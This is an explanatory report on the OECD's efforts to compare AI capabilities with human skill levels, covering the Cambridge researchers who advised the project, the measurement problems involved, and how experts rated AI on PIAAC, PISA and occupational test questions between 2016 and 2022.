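# Cambridge researchers and the OECD's comparisons of AI with human skills

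## What does it mean to compare AI with human skill levels?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, collects comparable statistics on countries and advises governments on policy. Its best-known products include international tests of what schoolchildren and adults can do. Since 2016, a team in its education research centre has tried to extend that work to artificial intelligence (AI). The team first asked specialists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. It later worked with outside experts to write nine five-level scales, the OECD AI Capability Indicators, and published a trial ("beta") version in June 2025. A few researchers affiliated with the University of Cambridge advised the project, rated AI and wrote chapters for it, and helped to write one of the scales. Much of the work rests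 on expert judgement, and it is unclear whether governments would do better to rely on the test results that AI researchers already publish.

The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI) launched the AI and the Future of Skills project in 2019 to find out which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what schooling would give most people some work-related capabilities that machines lack. Révai, Staneva and Baret set out these questions in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). In *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, Stuart Elliott calls the consequences for education the project's primary motive. The German labour ministry helped to pay for the project. In his foreword to Volume 1, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, described the work as a first step towards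 a "PISA for AI", after the OECD's test of 15-year-olds.

### What PISA and PIAAC measure

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD first ran in 2000, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Schleicher (2026) writes in *PISA 2025* that PISA aims to find out whether young people can use what they know to solve real-world problems. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann (2026) compared the method to an opinion poll because the OECD tests a carefully chosen sample in each country. In 2025, more than 760,000 students took the test, representing about 33 million in 91 countries and economies.

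The Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which does something similar for people aged 16 to 65. About 160,000 adults in 31 countries took part in the 2023 round, which covered literacy, numeracy and "adaptive" problem solving. Schleicher summarises literacy as accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts.

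PIAAC scores range from 0 to 500 points. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills and why does it matter* explains that the OECD divides this scale at fixed thresholds into proficiency levels, with six for literacy and numeracy, from "below Level 1" to Level 5. The average literacy score in 2023 was 260 points, and 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Adults at Level 1 can follow short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated, while those below it can at best understand short, simple sentences, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024). The OECD also sorts the test questions into levels by how hard adults find them. This attracted the AI project's researchers because they could try to infer which adults a machine resembles from the questions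 it can answer.

### From a score to a capability

Performance on a task is something an observer can record. A capability is a general ability, such as language or vision, that the observer infers from performance on many tasks, and the inference can go badly wrong. José Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, gives the example of chess. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s, yet AI needed another 20 years to reach human level at Go, a board game that looks as if it calls on the same talents, and it got there by completely different methods. Anyone who had concluded from the chess result that computers now possessed "strategic thinking" would have been wrong for two decades. (The OECD team keeps two words for the two cases: people have abilities, AI has capabilities.)

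AI researchers mostly measure task performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. The score is objective, but it depends on which tasks the makers happened to include. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a model that is strong in law can outscore one that is much stronger in chemistry, though there is no prior reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

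An expert rating is a specialist's judgement of what AI can do, made with or without test results. In the OECD's 2016 pilot study, computer scientists judged whether the technology of the time could answer each PIAAC question. The team combined their judgements to place AI on the PIAAC scale, although no AI system had taken the test. In *Overview*, a chapter of the project's second volume, Mila Staneva grants that direct tests of AI systems are more objective. But researchers build benchmarks for the problems they are working on, at a difficulty that suits current systems, so much ordinary work has no benchmark. Experts can still offer an opinion on such work. For example, the OECD later asked its raters whether a robot could move a paralysed patient.

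Suppose a language model answers 90% of the questions on a reading benchmark correctly, and a newspaper reports that it reads better than a quarter of adults. The score alone doesn't support that claim, which also requires knowing how a representative sample of adults would do on the same questions. To make the comparison, researchers could give the model PIAAC's literacy questions or ask experts how it would do on them. If the model could reliably answer the questions up to Level 2, it would outperform the 26% of adults at Level 1 or below, and the newspaper would be right about performance on the test. That result still wouldn't show whether the model could read a bus timetable with one line crossed out or a note in bad handwriting. Saying that the model reads as well as those adults is a claim about its capability, and it requires assuming that the observed test performance carries over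 to other reading tasks.

### Why equal scores need not mean equal ability

As Elliott puts it, an assessment only samples the capabilities of interest, and its users assume that the sample also tells them about the rest. This usually works with people, because test designers know a good deal about what healthy adults have in common. They do not test whether a candidate can see the page or has common sense. The OECD's *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of its 2023 report on PIAAC and AI, gives the example of a question that asks how many objects are in a picture. The question measures counting in people, but for a computer counting is trivial and recognising the objects is the hard part, so it measures object recognition instead. AI systems see far better now than when the OECD first used the example, but a gap in another skill that test designers take for granted would also spoil the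 comparison.

Developers can also overfit a system to one test, so that it excels there but still fails at tasks that differ only slightly. People cram for examinations too, but those who pass a reading test can almost always read.

Psychometricians, the specialists who design and check tests of mental traits, have an exact condition for when scores from two groups are comparable. They call it measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a standard model of the score on a single question:

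X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on question i and ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, say reading proficiency. The constant α_i is the part of the score that does not depend on the trait, λ_i (the "loading") is how strongly the score does depend on it, and ε_i is noise. Write F for the distribution of scores. The test is invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

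for every level y. In words: among test-takers with the same true level, belonging to the group makes no difference to the scores.

In an invented example of this failing, α is 0.2 and λ is 0.6 for people, so a person with a true level of 1 has an expected score of 0.8. For a language model trained on thousands of similar passages, α is 0.75 and λ is only 0.1, so it has the same expected score with a true level of just 0.5. If the model's true level then doubled to 1, its expected score would rise only to 0.85, and an observer would conclude that little had changed.

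Sühr and colleagues think this problem is serious enough that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They point out that a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may return a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died. Much of the evidence for their objection comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) cites work in which just reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire could substantially change a model's answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality and concludes that nobody should assume a test validated on people is valid for a language model. Reading and arithmetic tests are somewhat different because their questions have right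 answers, and a model that keeps getting them right has really solved them, whatever method it used. The objection therefore doesn't undermine a model's score on a PIAAC question, but anyone who uses that score to predict how the model will do on other tasks has to justify the inference.

The OECD knew of these difficulties but still saw good reasons to begin with human tests. Exact questions give experts something definite to judge. The tests come with data on how different age groups and occupations perform, the team can repeat the exercise years later, and teachers already understand the results. Equal scores may be all that matters to an employer whose task closely resembles the test question, but the comparison gets weaker as the task becomes less like the test.

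### What the OECD wanted from its indicators

By 2025 the team still compared AI with people but no longer used any single human test as the standard. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* lists four aims for the indicators. They should be understandable, conveying AI's strengths and limits plainly; policy relevant, with a bearing on education, employment and the economy; comprehensive, covering all critical aspects of what AI can do; and responsive, with regular updates to follow AI's progress.

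The first aim partly reflects dissatisfaction with benchmarks. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the team asked whether a score of 0.893 by OpenAI's model o1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, meant that AI was ready for use throughout the economy, and answered that no one really knows. Staneva had earlier compared the measures the team wanted to inflation or the unemployment rate, and suggested having between five and ten of them. A minister could easily follow so few measures, but each would have to summarise a great many different things, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of being comprehensive.

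The wish for a short list also explains the choice to describe capabilities instead of work tasks. Economists usually split occupations into tasks and ask which of them machines could do. The OECD objects that a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and that most of them draw on several skills, which a given AI technique may affect quite differently. A list that long doesn't clearly show what AI has just become able to do. Révai and colleagues also object that experts in the best-known study of this kind had to judge whole occupations from one-line task descriptions. That study put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. A later study that used more detailed data and looked at individual jobs put the average across 21 OECD countries at 9%.

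Comparing separate capabilities also has a drawback, because it can miss an AI system's inability to combine them. A real task requires several capabilities working together, and Elliott notes that a system may fail because one is too weak or because it cannot combine them.

Human skill levels are also a somewhat imperfect reference point. The OECD considers it an advantage that human abilities are relatively fixed over time, because scales tied to them should not go out of date as benchmarks do. Hernández-Orallo is less sure. He argues that people's skills, and even some abilities such as memory for facts, are changing as they rely on digital tools, and that testing people without those tools is unrealistic. The OECD also acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

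Unlike PIAAC, whose levels are based on a continuous scale of points, the OECD's AI indicators have only levels. These levels are ordinal, meaning they run from easier to harder for AI, but nobody knows whether the step from level 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. It would therefore be a mistake to describe AI at level 3 of 5 as 60% of the way to human ability, or to average its levels on the nine scales into a single grade.

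### The project's stages, 2016 to 2026

Most of these dates come from Staneva and from the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*.

- **2016:** Computer scientists rate AI on PIAAC questions in a pilot study, which the OECD publishes in October 2017.
- **2019:** CERI launches the AI and the Future of Skills project.
- **October 2020:** Psychologists and computer scientists meet online to review skill taxonomies and tests; their papers make up Volume 1 (2021).
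- **December 2021:** Experts again rate AI on PIAAC literacy and numeracy questions.
- **June 2022:** A larger group of computer scientists rates AI on PISA science questions.
- **July and September 2022:** Experts rate AI on occupational tasks, and four specialists repeat the numeracy exercise in September.
- **July 2023:** The OECD publishes a comparison of GPT models with 15-year-olds on PISA.
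- **November 2023:** The OECD publishes Volume 2, on the trials of 2021 and 2022.
- **November 2024:** The team closes its ratings for the new scales; 25 researchers review the scales late in the year.
- **3 June 2025:** The OECD releases the nine AI Capability Indicators in beta form.
- **Later in 2025:** The OECD publishes a technical report on how experts built the scales.
- **2026:** The OECD publishes its AI Exposure Measure, which links the indicators to occupations.

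## Who from Cambridge took part, and what did they contribute?

Four researchers with posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies AI, wrote for the first volume of the AI and the Future of Skills project in 2021. They were a small minority of the project's experts at every stage. Two of them, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke, were still contributing when the OECD released its indicators in 2025.

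| Person | Post at the time | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| José Hernández-Orallo | Professor in Valencia; also senior research fellow at CFI by 2021 | Adviser and chapter author (2021); rater of AI on PIAAC questions (December 2021); co-author of one of the nine scales (2025) |
| Lucy Cheke | CFI (2021) | Adviser and chapter co-author (2021); feedback on the second round of PIAAC ratings; "reviews or advice" on the indicators (2025) |
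| Marta Halina | CFI (2021) | Chapter co-author (2021) |
| Matthew Crosby | CFI (2021) | Chapter co-author (2021) |
| Marko Tešić | The OECD gives none | "Reviews or advice" on the indicators (2025) |
| Kexin Jiang Chen | Student in Valencia (2023–24) | Co-author of the indicators (2025) |

### Who counts as Cambridge

Hernández-Orallo is the hardest to assign to a university. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *José Hernández-Orallo*, he was a visiting fellow at CFI in 2017–18, on sabbatical from the Technical University of Valencia, and then became an associate fellow. The OECD's *Jose Hernandez-Orallo*, a speaker's biography from 2021, lists him as a professor in Valencia and a senior research fellow at CFI, but his chapter for the OECD that year gives only the Valencia address. He has since become a director of research at CFI, on partial leave from Valencia,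 according to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *José Hernández-Orallo*. Volume 1 had three Cambridge authors if we count by the addresses printed on its chapters, or four if we count by the posts people held.

Outside experts wrote 18 of the volume's 20 chapters. Cambridge supplied two of those chapters and four of the 23 experts the OECD names. It was better represented among the project's five "critical friends", whom the OECD team consulted while preparing the expert meeting and the volume. The five were Cheke, Hernández-Orallo, Kenneth Forbus, Patrick Kyllonen and Michael Schoenstein. The OECD calls their help crucial but doesn't record what any of them advised.

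Fewer Cambridge researchers took part after 2021. Staneva names 15 experts who rated AI in the second PIAAC exercise, and only Hernández-Orallo had a known Cambridge post. Staneva separately thanks Cheke for feedback. In Volume 2 (2023), the OECD thanks more than 60 people for rating AI or giving advice, including Hernández-Orallo but not Cheke, Halina or Crosby. The list also includes Bao Sheng Loe and Karina Vold, who have both written papers with Cambridge researchers. The OECD gives no institution for either, and those papers don't establish that they worked at Cambridge.

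For the 2025 indicators, the OECD names 33 authors, again without institutions. Hernández-Orallo is the only one with a confirmed Cambridge post. Another 33 people, including Cheke and Tešić, gave "reviews or advice". Elsewhere the OECD (2025) counts 32 authors and 25 reviewers for the technical chapters, so some of the people it thanked were probably advisers. It doesn't say whether Cheke and Tešić were reviewers or advisers. Tešić can only be counted as a possible Cambridge participant, because the OECD lists no institution beside the name.

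Jiang Chen's documented link is to Valencia, where Chen wrote the bachelor's thesis *Metacognition and critical thinking* (2024) in collaboration with what Chen calls the OECD AI Skills Reasoning Group. Hernández-Orallo, who supervised the thesis, has a second post at Cambridge, but that doesn't make Chen a Cambridge researcher.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, appears to have had no institutional role. The OECD mentions neither CSER nor CFI in its acknowledgements for the 2021, 2023 and 2025 reports. The two centres are easy to confuse because they share staff. For example, Burden gave both as addresses in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024). CSER's website also has a profile of Hernández-Orallo that includes papers he wrote with Cheke, Burden and others, but it lists his posts as Valencia and CFI. A profile on CSER's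 website is therefore weak evidence that CSER worked with the OECD.

### Hernández-Orallo on what to test

In his 2021 chapter, Hernández-Orallo advised the OECD to assess AI by its abilities rather than by the tasks it can complete. He described a skill, such as programming in Python or playing the guitar, as something a person learns and can forget, and an ability as a more lasting capacity that lets the person acquire skills. He expected tasks to change so quickly that a system with a fixed set of skills would soon be out of date, so AI would need general abilities to be worth more than human labour.

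That left the question of which abilities to assess. Psychologists have well-tested lists, but they base them partly on which abilities tend to occur together in people. Two quite different abilities can be listed as one because people who are good at one are usually good at the other, which may not be true of machines. Hernández-Orallo and Vold had therefore merged lists from human psychology, research on animal cognition and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

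The result was a list of 14:

- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation and learning
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- modelling other minds
- metacognition, which here means judging one's own abilities, limits and chances of success

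Hernández-Orallo gave six reasons against simply giving AI the tests that people take. One is the lack of measurement invariance, a condition that Sühr and colleagues later emphasised. Another is that people have bodies and act in the world, while an AI system may be only a component of something larger. One person can also take many tests, whereas in 2021 a claim that "AI" had passed two tests typically meant that two different systems had passed one each. Developers can build a system for a particular test. The behaviour of people and machines only partly overlaps, so a human test will miss any new behaviour in the machine. Finally, people and machines use very different resources, and the human labour behind AI, such as labelling training data, goes uncounted.

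A single general-purpose model can now attempt nearly any written test, so the point about separate systems is dated. His point about building for the test has held up better, and he had good evidence for it. Researchers needed less and less time to build a system that excelled at each new type of IQ problem, but the system could do nothing else. In 2016 no program came close to passing a science exam for American fourth-graders. Three years later language models did well on such exams, but slight changes to the questions could still cause them to answer wrongly.

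Even tests that researchers wrote for machines had problems. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system has to work out what a pronoun in a short text refers to, which seems to require common sense. Several systems scored very well by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording. Researchers call this the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that amazed audiences by responding to cues they hadn't noticed. In response, researchers created Winogrande, a much larger set of similar questions, but new language models quickly did well on that too.

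He recommended that the OECD encourage new testing protocols that are harder to game, count the data and computing power a system uses, and share detailed results. He also recommended that it learn from the methods of human testing without reusing the tests. New tests, he said, should have an "intrinsic scale", one that does not depend on the population taking them, just as a ruler measures a person's height without reference to anyone else's.

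The argument for such a scale is that the alternatives work badly. Nobody can sensibly average 90% on an image-recognition benchmark, 72% on Winogrande and 570 points in Pac-Man. Comparing each result with the human average doesn't help much, because that average is an arbitrary threshold. Percentiles are better, and Hernández-Orallo accepted them as a last resort, but they depend on how much people differ. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 95 and 100 on one test, while scores on another are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A system that scored 94 on both would come almost last on the first and beat most people on the second, mainly because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests.

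Such tests did not yet exist for most abilities, so he treated expert judgement as a stopgap. This is why he could warn against human tests and still join the OECD's PIAAC raters in December 2021.

### Cheke, Halina and Crosby on common sense

In *Common sense skills* (2021), Cheke, Halina and Crosby wrote about skills so ordinary that tests for adults leave them out. They pointed out that a chess grandmaster at a world championship can also make a coffee, find the bathroom and work the lights in a hotel room. Employers never ask about such skills because nearly every applicant has them, but they would have to ask about a machine. Cheke and colleagues argued that many jobs would be safe from full automation until AI acquired these skills.

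They drew on research with animals and young children to divide common sense into two broad groups. One concerns space and objects. It includes finding one's way, remembering where things are, seeing what an object can be used for, and object permanence, which is knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. It also includes "folk physics", such as expecting a ball to roll down a slope. A care robot would need object permanence to retrieve a hearing aid that had fallen behind a chair, and folk physics to put a drink down somewhere flat.

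The social family ranges from learning by watching others to inferring what they want or believe. It includes some fine distinctions, such as the one between imitation and what psychologists call emulation. If an adult carrying a stack of books turns on a light with her elbow, a child who imitates her will also use an elbow, while a child who emulates her will understand the goal and use a hand. Cheke and colleagues considered emulation arguably the best way to learn a task, but hard for AI. In their office example, a worker should process papers that someone has put on the desk, but not papers that have fallen there from a shelf.

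For testing, they proposed building on the Animal-AI Testbed, a set of 300 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The arena has walls, objects, gravity and friction, along with rewards to collect and penalties to avoid. Developers can train an AI agent in the arena, but not on the test tasks. The agent passes a task if it collects enough reward within the time limit. Most tasks are adapted from experiments that psychologists run on animals or children. Some are mazes, from a simple Y shape to a hub with many arms. In others, the reward moves out of sight, or the agent can reach it only by using a tool.

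The main advantage of this approach is that it keeps training and testing separate. A laboratory rat hasn't practised the maze hundreds of times before the experiment, so its success is evidence of how it navigates. The range of tasks also matters, because an agent that turned at random would choose the correct arm of a Y-shaped maze half the time. On this evidence, the best agents at the time could keep track of their own movements and showed the beginnings of mental maps and of inference about space and objects. Object permanence, episodic memory and folk physics still needed more research.

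Cheke and colleagues recommended testing AI's common sense with methods from animal and child psychology, adapting the tests so that they measure the skill rather than practice at the test, and extending the Testbed to social skills, which it did not cover. They warned that existing tests would not work unchanged, because many children's tests are designed to diagnose problems rather than measure ability, and other tests depend on the habits of a particular species.

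Hernández-Orallo also spoke well of the approach in his chapter, though he warned that developers might overfit to animal tests too if they became common. His endorsement was not independent, since his personal web page, *José Hernández-Orallo*, lists him as a 2019 co-organiser of the Animal-AI Olympics, the competition built around these tasks, which Crosby and Halina had helped to create. The Testbed is also not an obvious fit for everything the OECD wanted to measure, because it suits agents that see and move about, and a chatbot would need extra software to take the tests.

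### How much of the advice reached the 2025 indicators

The clearest sign of influence in 2021 is a minor citation. In the closing chapter of Volume 1, Elliott, the project's leader, cites Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the uncontroversial observation that computer scientists have often started from psychologists' materials when they assess AI.

The connection is better documented for metacognition. Hernández-Orallo included it in his list of 14 abilities, the OECD made "metacognition and critical thinking" one of its nine scales, and he co-authored that scale. Jiang Chen's thesis, which proposed ways to score how much metacognition a test question demands, also records work with the OECD before the team closed its ratings in November 2024. Much of this connection is through Valencia, however, so it would be misleading to credit the scale to Cambridge as an institution.

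Most other similarities between Hernández-Orallo's proposals and the OECD's scales do not show that he influenced the OECD. It described abilities instead of tasks, as he had urged. Judging by their names, its scales also have room for 12 of his 14 abilities. "Problem solving", for instance, could cover both planning and logical reasoning. The other two, auditory processing and attention, have no matching scale, and the OECD's creativity scale has no counterpart on his list. But he had assembled the list from categories that psychologists and AI researchers already used, and Kyllonen wrote a chapter on human abilities for the same volume, so the OECD could have arrived at much the same headings without him.

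The OECD describes its scales as tracing AI's progress towards full human equivalence, with the capabilities that are hardest for AI at the top. The scales therefore depend on both people and current AI systems, whereas Hernández-Orallo had wanted intrinsic tests, which would depend on neither. If AI masters something at level 5 before it masters something at level 4, the OECD will have to reorder the scale. Hernández-Orallo and Cheke pursued the intrinsic approach elsewhere. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which they wrote with 24 others, introduced ADeLe, a method that rates the demands of test questions.

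The OECD's beta release also doesn't follow the advice to develop new testing protocols, since it consists of level descriptions and expert ratings. It has no separate scale for common sense either. The scales for social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence cover some of the same problems as Cheke and colleagues' chapter, but any group of roboticists and psychologists would probably have raised them. Cheke's advice in 2025 might have affected any of the nine scales, or the draft consciousness scale that the OECD left out of the beta release. It isn't clear from the acknowledgements which.

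In his chapter, Hernández-Orallo described a method that links AI benchmarks to occupations through the 14 abilities. Experts judge which abilities each benchmark calls on, and researchers then match those abilities to tasks at work. The OECD's 2026 exposure measure also uses capabilities to link AI to occupations, but the measurements differ a good deal. The earlier method counted papers and media articles about each benchmark, which shows where researchers are putting their effort but not how well AI performs.

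## What happened when experts rated AI on tests written for people?

Between 2016 and 2022, the OECD asked computer scientists to judge AI against three kinds of tests written for people: PIAAC's questions for adults, PISA's science questions for 15-year-olds, and practical tasks from exams that qualify people for particular jobs. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports the best-known result, from the 2021 PIAAC ratings, that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The raters largely agreed about literacy, but they were so divided about numeracy that a single vote often decided whether AI was judged able to answer a question.

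The exercises differed in size and method. Most details below come from the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023).

| Exercise | Raters | What they judged | Possible answers | How the OECD combined them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC, May 2016 | 11 | Literacy, numeracy and problem-solving questions | Yes, Maybe, No | Majority |
| PIAAC, December 2021 | 11 | 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%, Don't know | Majority |
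| PIAAC numeracy, September 2022 | 4 specialists | The same 56 numeracy questions | As in 2021 | Majority, pooled with the 11 |
| PISA science, 2022 | 12 from the core group | 20 published questions | As in 2021 | Average |
| PISA science, 2022 | 33 new raters | The same 20 questions | Anything from 0% to 100% | Average |
| Occupational tasks, July 2022 | 12 | 13 tasks from six occupations | As in 2021 | Average, and a majority of seven |

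### The 2016 pilot

The 11 computer scientists in the pilot received the PIAAC questions in advance and then met for two days. They said whether AI could answer each question. Nobody had built a system to take PIAAC, so the OECD asked them to imagine one built by a development team with a year and up to $1 million. The team could adapt techniques that researchers had already described but could not invent new ones.

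The experts' answers put AI at about Level 2 of PIAAC's scale. The OECD pointed out that more than half of adults in OECD countries were at that level or below. In literacy, the majority of the experts thought AI could answer 55% of the questions.

The pilot also exposed faults in the method. Some raters used "Maybe" when they didn't know, while others used it to mean a hesitant yes. A numeracy question that asked people to count packaged bottles in a picture got the lowest rating, because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the machine vision of the time. In 2021 the OECD therefore asked raters which parts of a task AI could do if it couldn't do the whole task, but few answered and the team later dropped the question.

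### The 2021 repeat

Six of the original raters returned in December 2021 and five new ones joined them, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*. The 11 had a week to review the 113 questions and two weeks to rate them online. This time the OECD asked, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" An answer of 0% meant the rater was quite certain AI could not do the task, 25% meant it probably could not, and 50% meant "Maybe". The limits of one year and $1 million stayed the same.

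The OECD based the procedure on the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the group answered, and then answer again. This is meant to let them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior or most forceful. Ten days after the survey, the raters discussed the results online for four hours, focusing on the questions they had disagreed about. They could then change their ratings, but none of them did. Baret, Révai and colleagues think this was partly because raters had already said in the meeting how they would change their answers. The published percentages therefore show the raters' opinions from before the discussion.

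The results below show the percentage of questions that a majority of the experts said AI could answer. The numeracy column includes ratings from the four specialists who joined in 2022.

| Difficulty of question | AI, literacy, 2016 | AI, literacy, 2021 | Average adult, literacy | AI, numeracy, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100 | 100 | 90 | 67 |
| Level 2 | 71 | 93 | 68 | 75 |
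| Level 3 | 48 | 68 | 43 | 63 |
| Level 4 and above | 20 | 70 | 20 | 40 |

Experts' ratings of AI on the whole literacy test rose from 55% to 80% in five years. That fits with developers introducing large pre-trained language models in 2018 and quickly improving them. The experts often had one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-3, in mind.

The OECD compared AI's estimated score of 80% on the literacy test with the scores of adults at each level, and concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults. An adult in the middle of Level 3 would answer 67% of the questions correctly and one in the middle of Level 4 would answer 86%, according to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, so AI fell between the two. In PIAAC's first cycle, 54% of adults scored below Level 3 and another 35% were at Level 3, or about 90% in total. The figure therefore counts everyone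 at Level 3 as someone AI could outperform, although adults near the top of that level might well have matched it. It is safer to claim that AI could outperform the 54% below Level 3.

### How votes became a score

To decide whether AI could answer a question, the OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as No. It left out "Maybe" and "Don't know". It then used the answer that more than half of the remaining raters gave, and excluded the question if they tied. The team also tried two variations. One gave the less certain ratings of 25% and 75% less weight than ratings of 0% and 100%, and the other did the same but also counted each "Maybe" as half a Yes.

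These choices can reverse the verdict on a question. In an invented example with 11 raters, three answer 100%, four answer 0%, three answer "Maybe" and one doesn't know.

| Treatment of the invented votes | Yes | No | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" and "Don't know" left out | 3 | 4 | AI cannot do it |
| Each "Maybe" counted as half a Yes | 4.5 | 4 | AI can do it |
| "Maybe" left out, two-thirds majority required | 3 | 4 | None; the question drops out |
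| The rater who didn't know finds a system that can do it | 4 | 4 | None; the question drops out |

Four of the 11 experts decide the result in the first row. The experts' opinions of AI are the same in the first and second rows.

The three methods gave 80%, 81% and 83% over the whole literacy test, so the choice between them made little difference. On average, 78% of the raters who gave a definite answer to a question agreed with the verdict on it, although a fifth of all literacy ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know".

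Dropping questions had a larger effect, especially among the hardest ones. PIAAC has 12 literacy questions at Level 4 and above, and the raters reached a simple majority on ten of them. They thought AI could answer seven of those ten, which gives the 70% in the table. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* shows that requiring a two-thirds majority left only seven questions, of which the raters thought AI could answer six. AI's score rose to 86% because the stricter standard removed questions that the raters had disagreed about. If the OECD had counted the two questions without a simple majority as failures, the 70% would have been 58%. The OECD was right to warn readers about the results at this level.

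### Why numeracy produced a range

The numeracy ratings appear to make little sense. Experts rated AI higher on questions of medium difficulty than on the easiest ones, and they rated it lower than in 2016, by 16 percentage points at Level 3 and 35 at Level 4 and above. The OECD called the decline implausible and suggested that the 2016 raters may have been too optimistic because they had little research on problems like PIAAC's to go by.

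The average ratings of the 15 experts who judged numeracy covered almost the whole scale. Five averaged between 0% and 20%, and four between 80% and 100%. Few of the 15 therefore shared the group's verdict that AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions. On average, only 62% of the raters sided with the majority on a question. They reached a two-thirds majority on 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 in literacy.

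Oddly, the experts were also more certain about numeracy, where only 12% of their ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know". They were confidently answering different questions, which was more of a problem than not knowing what AI could do.

The OECD judged that AI performed more like an adult at Level 2 on the easier numeracy questions and more like an adult at Level 3 on the harder ones. The 57–88% range appears to run from the share of adults at or below Level 2 to the share at or below Level 3. It shows how much the result depends on which level AI is assigned to. It isn't a margin of error, and it doesn't reflect the full spread of opinion. The most pessimistic raters thought AI could answer hardly any of the questions, which would put it below nearly all adults.

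One question that divided the experts shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much she should get back for her last trip. The answer is the miles travelled times the rate per mile, plus a fixed daily allowance. Some experts rated AI highly on it because they said developers could train a system to answer it with enough similar tables. Others agreed that AI might solve this question, but gave it a low rating because they doubted that anyone could build a single system to answer every question in the test.

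The OECD had told the experts to imagine one system for all the numeracy questions, but not all of them did, and the instruction left open whether the system also had to handle similar questions from outside the test. This caused more disagreement about numeracy than about literacy because numeracy questions take more forms, including maps, graphs, tables and photographs. A similar dispute arose in literacy over a question with two bar charts. Some raters also thought that AI could find many of the answers by "shallow" processing, matching the wording of the question to a passage in the text. Raters who wanted a system that could interpret what it read gave lower ratings.

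When the OECD asked how such a system might work, the optimists and pessimists described different systems. One optimist proposed a set of programs, each trained on one type of question, with another program to sort the questions between them. The raters agreed that developers could build this, but that small changes to the questions would make it fail. Some pessimists imagined a single model trained on both text and images, and they gave low ratings because such models were still at an early stage.

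### Four mathematics specialists

In September 2022 the OECD brought in four researchers who worked on mathematical reasoning in AI: Pradeep Dasigi, Daniel Hendrycks, Aviv Keren and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski. It gave them nine sample questions and a fuller account of what PIAAC measures, and asked them, before rating, to describe one system that could take the whole test. It also replaced the $1 million budget, which the earlier raters had thought unrealistic, with the budget of a major commercial project. If a question required something like clicking on an answer, which a computer might fail to do for trivial reasons, raters could assume that developers had changed the format.

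This cleared up the confusion about scope, but the four experts still disagreed. Their average ratings had a standard deviation of 24 points, down from 35 among the first 11 experts but still above the 14 to 18 points in literacy and science. This time they disagreed because of the year that developers would have to prepare the system. The field was moving so fast that the most optimistic experts expected AI to be able to do the test within that year, while the most pessimistic one rated the systems that already existed. All four agreed that AI could not yet do the test but soon would.

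The specialists' combined rating was close to the first group's. The OECD took this as a sign that neither the new instructions nor the different expertise had much effect on group ratings. But the similarity could easily be a coincidence, because there were only four specialists, two in the middle and two towards the pessimistic end.

### PISA science and the larger group

The OECD also wanted to know whether a bigger group would give better answers. In 2022, 12 of its regular experts rated AI on 20 PISA science questions and discussed the results. The team then asked 189 other people to rate the same questions without talking to each other. Sixty-three showed interest and 33 finished the survey. More than half of the experienced researchers offered €800 completed it, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

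For PISA, the OECD averaged the ratings instead of taking a majority. On average, the regular experts were 78% confident that AI could answer the easy questions, 62% for the medium ones and 56% for the hard ones. The new raters averaged 73%, 53% and 45%. These figures measure the raters' confidence, not AI's test scores. If every rater were 60% confident about every question, the average would be 60%, but AI might still get all of them right. Averaging does use every rater's opinion, and it keeps the questions on which raters disagree.

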